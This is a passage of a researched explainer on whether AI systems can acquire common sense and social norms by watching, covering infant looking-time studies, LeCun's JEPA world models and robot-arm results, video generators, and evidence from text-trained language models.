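# Can AI systems acquire common sense and moral norms by observation?

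## What common sense, norms and learning by observation mean

People learn much of what they know by watching, both about how objects behave and about what other people expect of them. Researchers in computer science, psychology and robotics disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn these things from video, text or the conduct of the people around it.

A new assistant carrying a loaded lunch tray in a care home has to know, without being told, that the soup will slop if she turns sharply, that the tray will fall if she leaves it half over the edge of a table, and that a resident who walks behind a pillar will come out on the other side. She also has to find out where the residents queue, whether she may use their first names, and that the unlabelled chair by the window is Mr Hale's. Knowing more physics would not help her learn these customs.

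Predicting what will happen, knowing what people approve of, and acting accordingly are separate abilities, and in both people and machines, having one doesn't guarantee having the others. A restaurant worker might predict what will happen in the dining room without knowing what the people there approve of. She might also know what they approve of but not act on that knowledge, say at the end of a long shift when the manager is out of the building.

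### Common sense and world models

In AI research the phrase "common sense" goes back to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which proposed a program called the advice taker. The program would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. On McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. Common sense in this sense is a skill at inference, and people would supply the knowledge by stating it. McCarthy started with stated knowledge because the learning programs of the time could improve only in ways that their programmers had foreseen. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, but it could never have learned an abstract principle of play because it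 had no simple way to represent one. McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it from experience.

Most researchers now use "common sense" more for the knowledge than for the inference. They mean the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly every adult has and seldom states. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), a planning document from the US defence research agency DARPA, gives some examples: anyone can say whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, and nobody who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" pictures a canyon in the air. Such unstated knowledge is a problem for McCarthy's plan, because somebody has to notice it before writing it down. Cyc, by then a 35-year effort to write common sense out in logic, covered a great deal, but Gunning judged that it had never become generally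 useful, mainly because its precisely defined symbols did not match people's blurry concepts.

Intuitive physics is the part of common sense that concerns objects. It is the untaught expectation that objects persist, stay solid, move continuously and fall when unsupported. It involves no equations, and the assistant with the tray relies on it at every step.

A world model is the part of a system that makes predictions. The idea comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, so that it can try out alternatives without suffering the consequences of bad ones. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a set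 of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations much as the tide does and so gives the height of the water at a particular place. One uses such a model by translating an outside event into the model's terms, running the model, and translating the result back. An engineer can use this method to test whether a bridge would hold a train without building the bridge. Craik added that any working model is a kind of analogy and is bound to break down somewhere, a caution that also applies to today's learned models.

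The term "world model" has since become very loose. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of the field, reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that it has come to stand for whatever present AI systems lack. Companies apply it to programs that turn a text prompt into a three-dimensional scene and to generators of explorable virtual landscapes. In the loose sense, a world model predicts how a situation will develop, while in the strict sense, which is close to Craik's, it also predicts how the situation will change if the system acts on it. Someone who has watched many trays fall may be good at predicting when one will fall and still not know how far she can tilt one herself. Much of the dispute among LeCun, Tenenbaum and others is about how much of the strict kind a machine can get from watching alone.

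### Social norms

A social norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, usually backed by disapproval of those who break it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more precisely as an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community (i) actually follow it and (ii) demand that others follow it too. Condition (i) corresponds to what psychologists call a descriptive norm, or what people commonly do, and condition (ii) to an injunctive norm, or what they commonly approve or disapprove of. Malle and colleagues count queueing to order coffee as a norm, but taking milk in it as a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody insists that others should.

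The two conditions usually hold together, but when customs change, people sometimes keep demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise. Demands vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues describe a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), with a confidence interval around the value to represent how common the behaviour is. Norms are also local, which is a bigger problem for a learner. When the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to one scene.

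Malle and colleagues put moral norms and conventions under the same definition, but the difference matters for what a machine would have to learn. A moral norm concerns harm, fairness or people's rights, and those who hold it think it is binding even where no local rule forbids the act. A convention holds because a group has settled on it, and the group could have settled on something else. Taking a resident's pudding breaks a moral norm, while the order in which people at different tables fetch theirs is a convention. An observer may well confuse the two if it sees only that most people comply and that somebody objects when one of them does not.

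Malle and colleagues also distinguish having a norm from complying with it. An agent represents the norm if it knows that the two conditions hold. It complies only if it also tries to follow the instruction because they hold. Under their definition, an agent can therefore tell what people approve of without acting accordingly.

### Watching, acting, being corrected, being told

The new assistant can learn by watching, by trying things and seeing what happens, from colleagues' corrections, and from what they tell her. Seeing a colleague scold somebody else counts as watching rather than correction, because she isn't the one being scolded. In ordinary life people learn from a mix of these sources, and the arguments about machines are largely about which of them a learner could do without.

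Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a much simpler program than an adult mind, a "child machine", and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", though he allowed that one might equally build in a complete system of logic. He named three ingredients of an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. But he divided the problem into only two parts, the child program and its education, leaving out the other experience, which is where learning by watching would belong.

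Turing's remarks on correction have held up better. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, each one gives the pupil at most one bit of information, so *n* signals carry at most *n* bits. In Turing's example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. He therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders. He did not think eyes or legs were essential, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

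A learner gets far more information from watching than from being corrected, but nobody has selected that information to help it learn. In an example from Malle and colleagues, eating ice cream and queueing for it may be equally common sights at a beach in summer, but only the queueing follows a norm. An onlooker might infer this because the line is orderly while people eat in all sorts of ways, and because each person in line would rather not wait. Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, because when everybody obeys one there is usually no behaviour to see. Scolding would reveal the rule, but it is rare in communities where people behave well, and hardly anyone gets praised for queueing. Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent machine, and they recommended that designers build in a starting set of norms. Their argument is a good one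 for a robot that begins with nothing and looks on, but it is weaker for a system that has first read a vast amount of what people have written about each other's behaviour.

For machines, learning by watching now mostly means self-supervised learning. The training program hides part of the data, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the error. The data need no labels because they already contain the answer; in video, as Gunning points out, the later frames show what happened next. The choice of what to predict matters a good deal. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* gives the example of a suburban street, where a model that works pixel by pixel may focus on the moving leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light.

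Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text, then usually adjust them to be helpful assistants. It is unclear whether the first stage counts as learning by observation or as being told. The model takes no part in the conversations it learns from, so it is more like someone overhearing them, but much of that text is people telling each other things.

### How to test what an infant expects

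Neither infants nor models that only process video can report their expectations, so researchers use the violation-of-expectation test, which compares an infant's or a model's surprise at a possible and an impossible event. The method came out of a disagreement with the psychologist Jean Piaget. He had observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, even when they have just seen it go there, and concluded that the toy no longer existed for them. But perhaps they just could not yet combine two actions, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore wanted a test that required only looking.

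The experimenters sat 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, in front of a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the infant lost interest, defined as a fall in looking time of at least half. Then they stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box were gone. Two experimenters created this illusion using a one-way mirror and a second screen.

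The infants had already tired of watching the full swing, so if they were not thinking of the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing because it was new. Instead, they looked longer at the full swing (*p* = 0.0004). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

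Psychologists have argued ever since about whether longer looking means surprise. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, accustomed each of 36 infants to one of three events (a full swing with no block, a full swing seemingly through a block, or a short swing up to a block), then tested them on all three and on a short swing with no block. They concluded that preferences for novel and for familiar sights determined the looking times. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method, which one of them helped to invent. One experiment they describe had no familiarisation phase, so familiarity from earlier trials cannot explain its result. Infants of four and a half months saw a hand let go of a box in mid-air, and the box stayed where it was. They looked longer at this than at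 a box released on a platform, and the difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

The best evidence on the method as a whole comes from a pooled analysis of 76 studies, with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) found that infants looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. This effect is modest and may be somewhat inflated, since one of two statistical checks found signs of publication bias. But infants responded differently to unexpected events than to visually new ones. Getting them thoroughly used to a scene beforehand strengthened only their response to visual novelty, and only the response to unexpected events was weaker in older infants. These differences would be hard to explain if novelty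 caused both responses.

Paulus (2022) argued that researchers should stop using the method. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults while they watched events of this kind. Areas involved in directed attention responded differently to expected and unexpected events, but early visual areas did not. This is evidence against a purely visual explanation, at least in adults.

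More importantly for the question of learning, the drawbridge result cannot show whether the infants were born with the expectation or learned it, because at five months old they had already spent months looking at the world. Margoni and colleagues accept that findings of this kind typically reveal little about how infants acquire their expectations.

In the machine version of the test, researchers show a video model a possible or an impossible clip and compute how far its prediction was from the later frames. The size of the error serves as the measure of surprise. Researchers don't have to interpret a gaze, but novelty is still a concern, since a clip can be hard to predict just because it looks unusual.

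### The main positions

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, holds that machines should acquire a world model chiefly by watching, with video as the main source. Many researchers who work on language models argue that text already contains most of the common sense a machine needs. In 2018, Gunning listed two routes to common sense: reading the Web and learning from experience as a child does. Elizabeth Spelke, a co-author of the drawbridge study, is the best-known defender of the view that some knowledge of objects and agents must be present from the start. According to 蒋, Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that enlarging world models will be enough to reproduce the richness of human understanding.

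The view that a learner must act comes from Piaget, who held that infants come to understand objects by acting on them. The view that a learner also needs correction has a precedent in Turing's idea of a teacher. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the leading advocate of inferring values from behaviour. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers the reward function that would best explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which an agent is assumed to maximise. Malle and colleagues doubt that this technique is enough for norms that apply only to some people, because a machine that observed a classroom in this way would infer that the teacher was breaking the rules.

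## The case for learning common sense from video

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out the case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a paper on how machines could learn to represent the world, predict and act "largely by observation". He has since repeated the argument in many lectures. In March 2026 his new company, AMI Labs, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion to pursue this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

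In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI could pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but not clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do the first time somebody asks. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while carmakers have billions of hours of driving recordings and still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun attributes this difference to the world model that the teenager already has at her first lesson, which lets her predict what a manoeuvre will do without trying it.

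LeCun thinks she got most of that model by watching. In 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese text of his keynote at a computer vision conference in September 2026, he describes when babies learn different things about the world. They distinguish living from lifeless things at three or four months, and they learn early on that hidden objects still exist. They don't expect every unsupported object to fall until about nine months. Before three months they can hardly grasp anything, so he asks how they could be learning then, if not by observation. His date for falling objects looks late compared with the floating-box experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, where the infants were four and a half months old. But even those infants had probably been awake for over a thousand hours, which is plenty of time to learn by watching.

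*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), a tutorial on LeCun's method, gives a reason to learn common sense from video rather than text. Language is already a compressed record of what people know, so a model that predicts the next word has to model how people communicate, whereas a model that predicts video has to account for objects that persist, move and pass behind each other.

### Counting the bytes

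LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation. A typical language model trains on about 3×10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text), which is some 20 trillion words. At 3 bytes per token, that makes 0.9×10¹⁴ bytes, and a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8×10⁷ seconds. Her two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and LeCun reckons that each fibre carries about one byte per second. Two million bytes a second over that time comes to about 1.1×10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the language model's total. (The Chinese text of the September talk has 60,000 waking hours, which must be a slip, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours of any kind.)

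The multiplication is right, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much information a child receives. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, as many as she would in an hour at a street market. Even at the market, much of the data is redundant, because each moment looks much like the one before.

LeCun does at least count the signal after the retina has compressed it from 60–100 million light-sensitive cells to a million optic nerve fibres. A better reply, which his method also suggests, is that self-supervised learning depends on repetition, because a model can predict a hidden part of its data only if the visible part has something in common with it. It could learn nothing from successive frames as unrelated as the static on an untuned television. The repetition in video is therefore useful to the learner, though it still makes the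 byte count a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

Blind children are harder for this argument to explain. A child blind from birth receives almost nothing through the optic nerve, yet she learns that soup spills and cups fall. In his September talk, LeCun attributed the 10¹⁴ bytes to sight and touch together, although the calculation includes only the optic nerve. Touch and hearing may well explain how a blind child learns without video, so she is weak evidence that words alone would be enough. But they don't strengthen the case for video in particular, because a camera doesn't record how a cup feels, and a child learns by touch mostly by handling things herself.

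LeCun's argument would be stronger if it compared how many words the child and the language model receive. Even if somebody had talked to the child at 250 words a minute for all of her 16,000 waking hours, she would have heard 240 million words, less than one eighty-thousandth of what the model gets. She evidently did not acquire her common sense through sheer volume of language. But counting words or bytes can't show whether she got it by watching, by handling things or partly by inheritance.

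### Why predicting pixels produces a blur

The obvious way to learn from video is to train a model to predict the next frames, but much of what a camera will record next depends on things that are not yet in the picture, such as whether somebody is about to walk into the room. In work that LeCun published with Mathieu and Couprie in 2016, this uncertainty made the predicted frames blurry.

The blur follows from scoring such a model by its squared error. In a simple example, a white ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. Only the two pixels where the ball could end up are scored, with white as 1 and black as 0. A model that always predicts left has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, since both pixels are then wrong, so its average error is 1. A model that predicts grey, or 0.5, for both pixels has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 every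 time. It scores better even though neither outcome looks like its prediction. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible futures, and averaging different sharp pictures produces a blurred one.

Language models don't have this problem because they assign probabilities to a fixed list of tokens. A model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each without producing a word halfway between them. Nobody can list all possible video frames this way.

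### How JEPA works

LeCun's solution is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the network predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part of its input instead of the pixels. The summary is an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns to compute. If the summary omits the position of every leaf on a tree, the model doesn't have to predict the leaves.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the version for video that LeCun's group built at Meta. It has three parts. An encoder, *E*, turns a clip with patches cut out of it, *x*, into embeddings. A predictor, *P*, takes these embeddings together with markers, Δ, for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the embeddings of what was there. A target encoder, *Ē*, processes the complete clip, *y*, and so supplies the right answers. Training minimises the difference between prediction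 and answer over the missing patches:

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean that one adds up the absolute differences, number by number.

A model trained to predict embeddings can reach zero error without learning anything about the video. If the encoder gives every clip the same embedding, the predictor only has to output that embedding each time. Researchers call this representation collapse.

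V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by using a slowly updated target encoder, *Ē*, whose weights are a running average of the weights that *E* has had during training. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to match the targets, but never adjusts the targets to make them easier to match. This works in practice, though nobody fully understands why, since the constant embedding would still give zero error if training reached it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

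Maes and colleagues use the other remedy, a regulariser, which is an extra penalty in the training objective. Their regulariser, SIGReg, penalises embeddings unless they form a round cloud with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution in every direction. Because the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard to test directly, SIGReg projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether the points on each line form a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that matches the target distribution along every possible line also matches it as a whole. If all the embeddings were identical, they would form a single spike on each line, and the penalty would be large. The whole objective is prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, with λ = 0.1, and the model needs no lagging copy.

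Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a useful summary. An unchanging background is very easy to predict, and Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWAM* that JEPAs can favour persistent but distracting features over the things a robot needs to track.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, the model learned from a million still images and over a million hours of internet video, much of it tutorials and other YouTube clips. The data did not record what people were trying to do or which commands their muscles received, but the researchers did filter the largest collection to resemble standard research datasets of people doing things.

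The resulting model predicts missing pieces of video, so it is a world model only in the loose sense. To build one in the strict sense, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Given the current embedding and an action, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the embedding of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Each action is a list of seven numbers for the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip.

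The researchers set the arm a task by giving the system a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar embedding. It draws 800 random candidates, keeps those whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, draws new candidates near those, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan and can move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.

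Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns to imitate recorded actions, and with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted to the same robot recordings. The table gives the success rates in the second laboratory, where they tested all three models.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
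|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 50% | 0% |

With ten trials, the percentages are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, probably because of luck or a difference in set-up. The researchers also helped the robot with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Still, the robot handled unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room after 62 hours of robot data, which is good evidence that the million hours of video taught the encoder something useful.

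V-JEPA 2-AC only partly supports the case for learning by watching. It never moved an arm during training and learned from recordings of other people's actions, but these included exact readings of what the hand did, which ordinary video lacks. In his slides, LeCun mentions work on inferring the actions from the video itself, which would make those readings unnecessary. He does not claim that watching is enough, and a 2026 paper he wrote with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik also includes a role for learning by action.

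The experiment also bears on the byte argument. A million hours is more than 60 times the waking life of LeCun's four-year-old, yet the system failed to grasp a box in roughly three attempts out of four. But the child sees one continuous scene through her own eyes, while the model gets unrelated clips of at most about 16 seconds. LeCun says in his slides that V-JEPA has "some level of common sense", citing tests of intuitive physics like those for infants, and that modest wording seems about right.

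### LeWorldModel and what followed

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has 15 million parameters (adjustable weights), against a billion in the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from recordings of simulated tasks and the actions taken in them, with SIGReg to prevent collapse. Maes and colleagues found that it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, whose encoder had already been trained on about 124 million images. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

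It also lost on the easiest task, getting from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg was the cause, because such a simple world has too little variety to fill a round cloud in 192 dimensions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to take this seriously. It proves that a JEPA with this kind of regulariser recovers the hidden variables behind its observations, up to a linear transformation, in a class of worlds whose variables change by steady rules plus random noise. But within that class, the guarantee holds only if the variables have a Gaussian distribution. The position of a drifting object might come close to that, but whether a door is locked would not. The paper also proves, however, that small departures from its assumptions do only limited damage.

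Planning far ahead is the bigger weakness, because errors accumulate with each predicted step. Fu and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on ten simulated tasks and found an average success rate of 50.9%. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, the rate was 10.9%. Their own model, LeWAM, reached 93.5% on the ten tasks but only 46.2% on the four with distant goals. The improvement came partly from imitation. LeWAM predicts the next embedding as LeWorldModel does, but it also learns to produce actions like those in the recordings, and its planner starts from these actions instead of random ones.

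A result from October complicates LeCun's case against text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) addresses the conjecture that models, as they grow, come to represent the world in the same way even if they are trained on different kinds of data. The paper proves that JEPAs do so, up to a rotation, if they learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. A 109-million-parameter JEPA trained only on text matched the embeddings of image models better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. It needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same texts. These results support JEPA as a method. They also suggest that the weakness of language models lies more in next-token prediction than in text itself, although ordinary text doesn't come in pairs that describe the same scene.

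LeWorldModel lists affiliations with universities and a Samsung laboratory, but not with AMI Labs. AMI Labs had about a dozen people and no product in early June, Tech Times reported. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who had helped to build V-JEPA 2 at Meta, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

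### The rival route through generated video

Many companies that also want machines to learn from video still predict pixels, or something close to them. Google DeepMind's Veo generates clips from a description, and its Genie 3 generates a scene that a user can move around in, producing new frames in response to each movement. IBM counts both as world-model programmes. According to 雷峰网, the hope behind such systems is that if the next frame becomes realistic enough, the laws of physics will emerge from the pixels by themselves. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced its own model in *Atlas* (2026). The company writes that world models "understand how worlds appear, behave, and evolve", and it expects Atlas to keep improving with more computing power.

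These systems avoid the blur because they draw one possible future at random and render it sharply, rather than averaging them all. The white ball goes left in one clip and right in the next. Atlas can produce a minute of high-resolution video. The claim in LeCun's slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on noisy, continuous data such as video is no longer tenable for video generation.

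LeCun's objection to calling video generators world models is partly a matter of definition. On his slides, he lists world simulators and video generators among the things world models should not be, and says world models should predict the outcome of an action "in abstract representation space". Genie 3 responds to a user's actions, so it meets at least part of this definition, but its predictions are not abstract. The abstraction requirement has some merit. Kelvin's tide predictor worked without producing an image of the sea. A robot predicting whether a tray will tip does not need the reflections on the soup, but a video generator has to compute them anyway.

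The practical evidence for this is the comparison with Cosmos. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, far more than V-JEPA 2, but it took four minutes to plan each action, so a single pick-and-place attempt would have taken over an hour. It also never succeeded at pick-and-place. However, the team that built V-JEPA 2 ran the comparison, and by their own account nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before. Developers of generative models have since found ways around the delay. Fu and colleagues describe Fast-WAM, which learns from video prediction during training but skips generating the video when the robot has to act. If this works as well as full generation, the two approaches are closer than their supporters claim, since generating video would then be useful mainly for training.

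### Where the aims come from

Learning from video lets a machine make predictions, but it doesn't give the machine goals. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the researchers supplied the goal as a photograph of the desired result.

LeCun intends it to be that way. The abstract of his 2022 paper speaks of behaviour "driven through intrinsic motivation", and his 2026 lecture explains how a designer would supply the motives. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a task objective, while guardrail objectives rule out or penalise unsafe states on the way. If the world model predicts the states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for a given sequence of actions, the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total

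*C*task(*s*ₙ) + *C*guard(*s*₁) + … + *C*guard(*s*ₙ)

In LeCun's example, a traveller in a New York office wants to get to Paris. A high-level planner measures the distance to Paris and sets a subgoal of getting to the airport. A lower-level planner then works out how to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at both levels. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action without being able to predict its effects.

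AMI Labs writes that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". The wording matters because if a guardrail is only one more penalty in the planner's total score, a sufficiently attractive task can outweigh it. A designer who wants a firm prohibition has to make it a limit that the search may not cross. Either way, the system can stay within the guardrail only as far as its predictions are right.

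A machine that learned by watching people would still get its aims from its designers. V-JEPA 2 can already predict some of what people do. Given a video from a cook's viewpoint, its top five predictions of her action one second later include the right one about 40% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action in the test. In one clip, it correctly predicted that the cook would wash the sink. That prediction is about a descriptive norm at most. It doesn't establish whether the cook ought to wash the sink, or give the machine any reason to wash one itself. A robot in the care home might learn from video that Mr Hale gets upset when somebody takes his chair, but it would leave the chair alone only if its designers had given it the aim of not upsetting residents. LeCun's proposal leaves designers to work out which aims to build in.

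JEPA also has a difficulty of its own, because its guardrails work on predicted embeddings and the encoder has learned to leave out whatever it could not predict. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the general layout of the scene was right, but finer details such as the angle of the robot's hand were partly lost. A resident's wince is also a small detail and hard to predict, so the encoder may drop it, and a guardrail against causing pain could not then take it into account.

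## The case that text already supplies common sense

Many language model researchers think a machine doesn't need video to acquire common sense, because people have already written down most of what it would learn from watching. Billions of people have seen trays fall and guests take offence, and their writing records both what they saw and what they concluded. By LeCun's own count, a language model is trained on nearly as many bytes of text as a child takes in through her eyes in four years.

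The argument is that predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes. Suppose a waitress in a story leaves a tray of soup half over the edge of a table, and then somebody slams the door. A model can guess that the next word is "fell" from the words that usually appear near "tray" and "edge". But if someone catches the tray, then a page later there should be soup to eat and no broken bowl to sweep up, and word associations help little in predicting that. A model that keeps track of the tray will make better predictions, so training should favour it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare this hope to the history of astronomy, in which Kepler found patterns that predicted the planets' positions and Newton later found the law behind them.

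### What blind people learn from language

The best human evidence for the argument comes from people blind from birth. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar words were in meaning, including visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, a study of deaf and blind children, the two groups gave virtually indistinguishable answers. Blind children also use "look" and "see" appropriately. Blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", which suggests that they don't treat visual words as merely abstract. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* adds that blind people's knowledge of objects and events that people usually learn about by sight strongly resembles sighted people's.

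This is a problem for the most radical "embodied" theories of meaning. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* describes these theories as claiming that understanding a concept depends completely on re-enacting what the body has sensed and done. Someone who has never seen anything sparkle has no such experience to re-enact.

Findings from blind people are weaker evidence about machines, because blind people also learn by touch and hearing, while a model trained only on text has no such experience to connect words to. We would also expect text to teach similarity judgements best, because writers use "sparkle" and "glitter" in much the same sentences. These judgements don't show whether a person or a model could work out which of two unfamiliar surfaces would sparkle.

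### The sceptics and their tests

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two long-standing critics of language models, argue that these systems learn how words go together but not how the things those words refer to behave. According to 蒋, Melanie Mitchell says that language models make many mistakes when a question involves space or a physical scene, for example when a user uploads a map and asks about it. In *From language models to world models*, Chatellier (2026) makes the usual objection that such models can describe how to drive a car but have only an "encyclopaedic" understanding of gravity, friction and causes.

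蒋 illustrates the difference with a glass that somebody knocks off a table. When asked what will happen, a chatbot explains potential energy and stress waves at length, while a child of five or six says that the glass breaks. The chatbot's answer is long-winded but not wrong, so the example is better evidence of its style than of its common sense.

In 2012 Davis, Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern proposed a better test based on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know about trophies and suitcases, and Davis and his colleagues hoped that no machine could do it by counting words. By about 2020 language models were answering around nine in ten correctly, and they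 went on to solve many of the tests that followed. The scores alone couldn't show whether the models had acquired the common sense in question or the test had never required it.

SimpleBench is a current test of this kind, covering space and time, social intelligence and trick questions. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in late 2025. On 8 September 2026, the leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The human average is 83.7%.

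That average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The best models are therefore level with these nine people rather than clearly ahead. Still, the benchmark uses questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for models, and the models caught up within about two years. The claim that language models in general lack everyday knowledge is no longer credible. It is harder to say how much of that knowledge comes from text, because the strongest models now learn from images too.

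### A board inside the network

A high score doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers, so researchers have also examined models' internal workings. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. They trained a network to predict the next move using only transcripts of games, each a list of at most 60 squares. They gave it no board or rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

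To test whether the network was tracking the board, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. With these, they could determine whether nearly any square was black, white or empty. When they then altered the internal states to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The network was therefore using this information, which it had learned from sequences of symbols alone.

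Vafa and colleagues later found that such a network may represent less of the board than the probes suggest. They took networks that had learned to predict moves from a million games and trained them further to output the position of every disc. The resulting boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had recovered just enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

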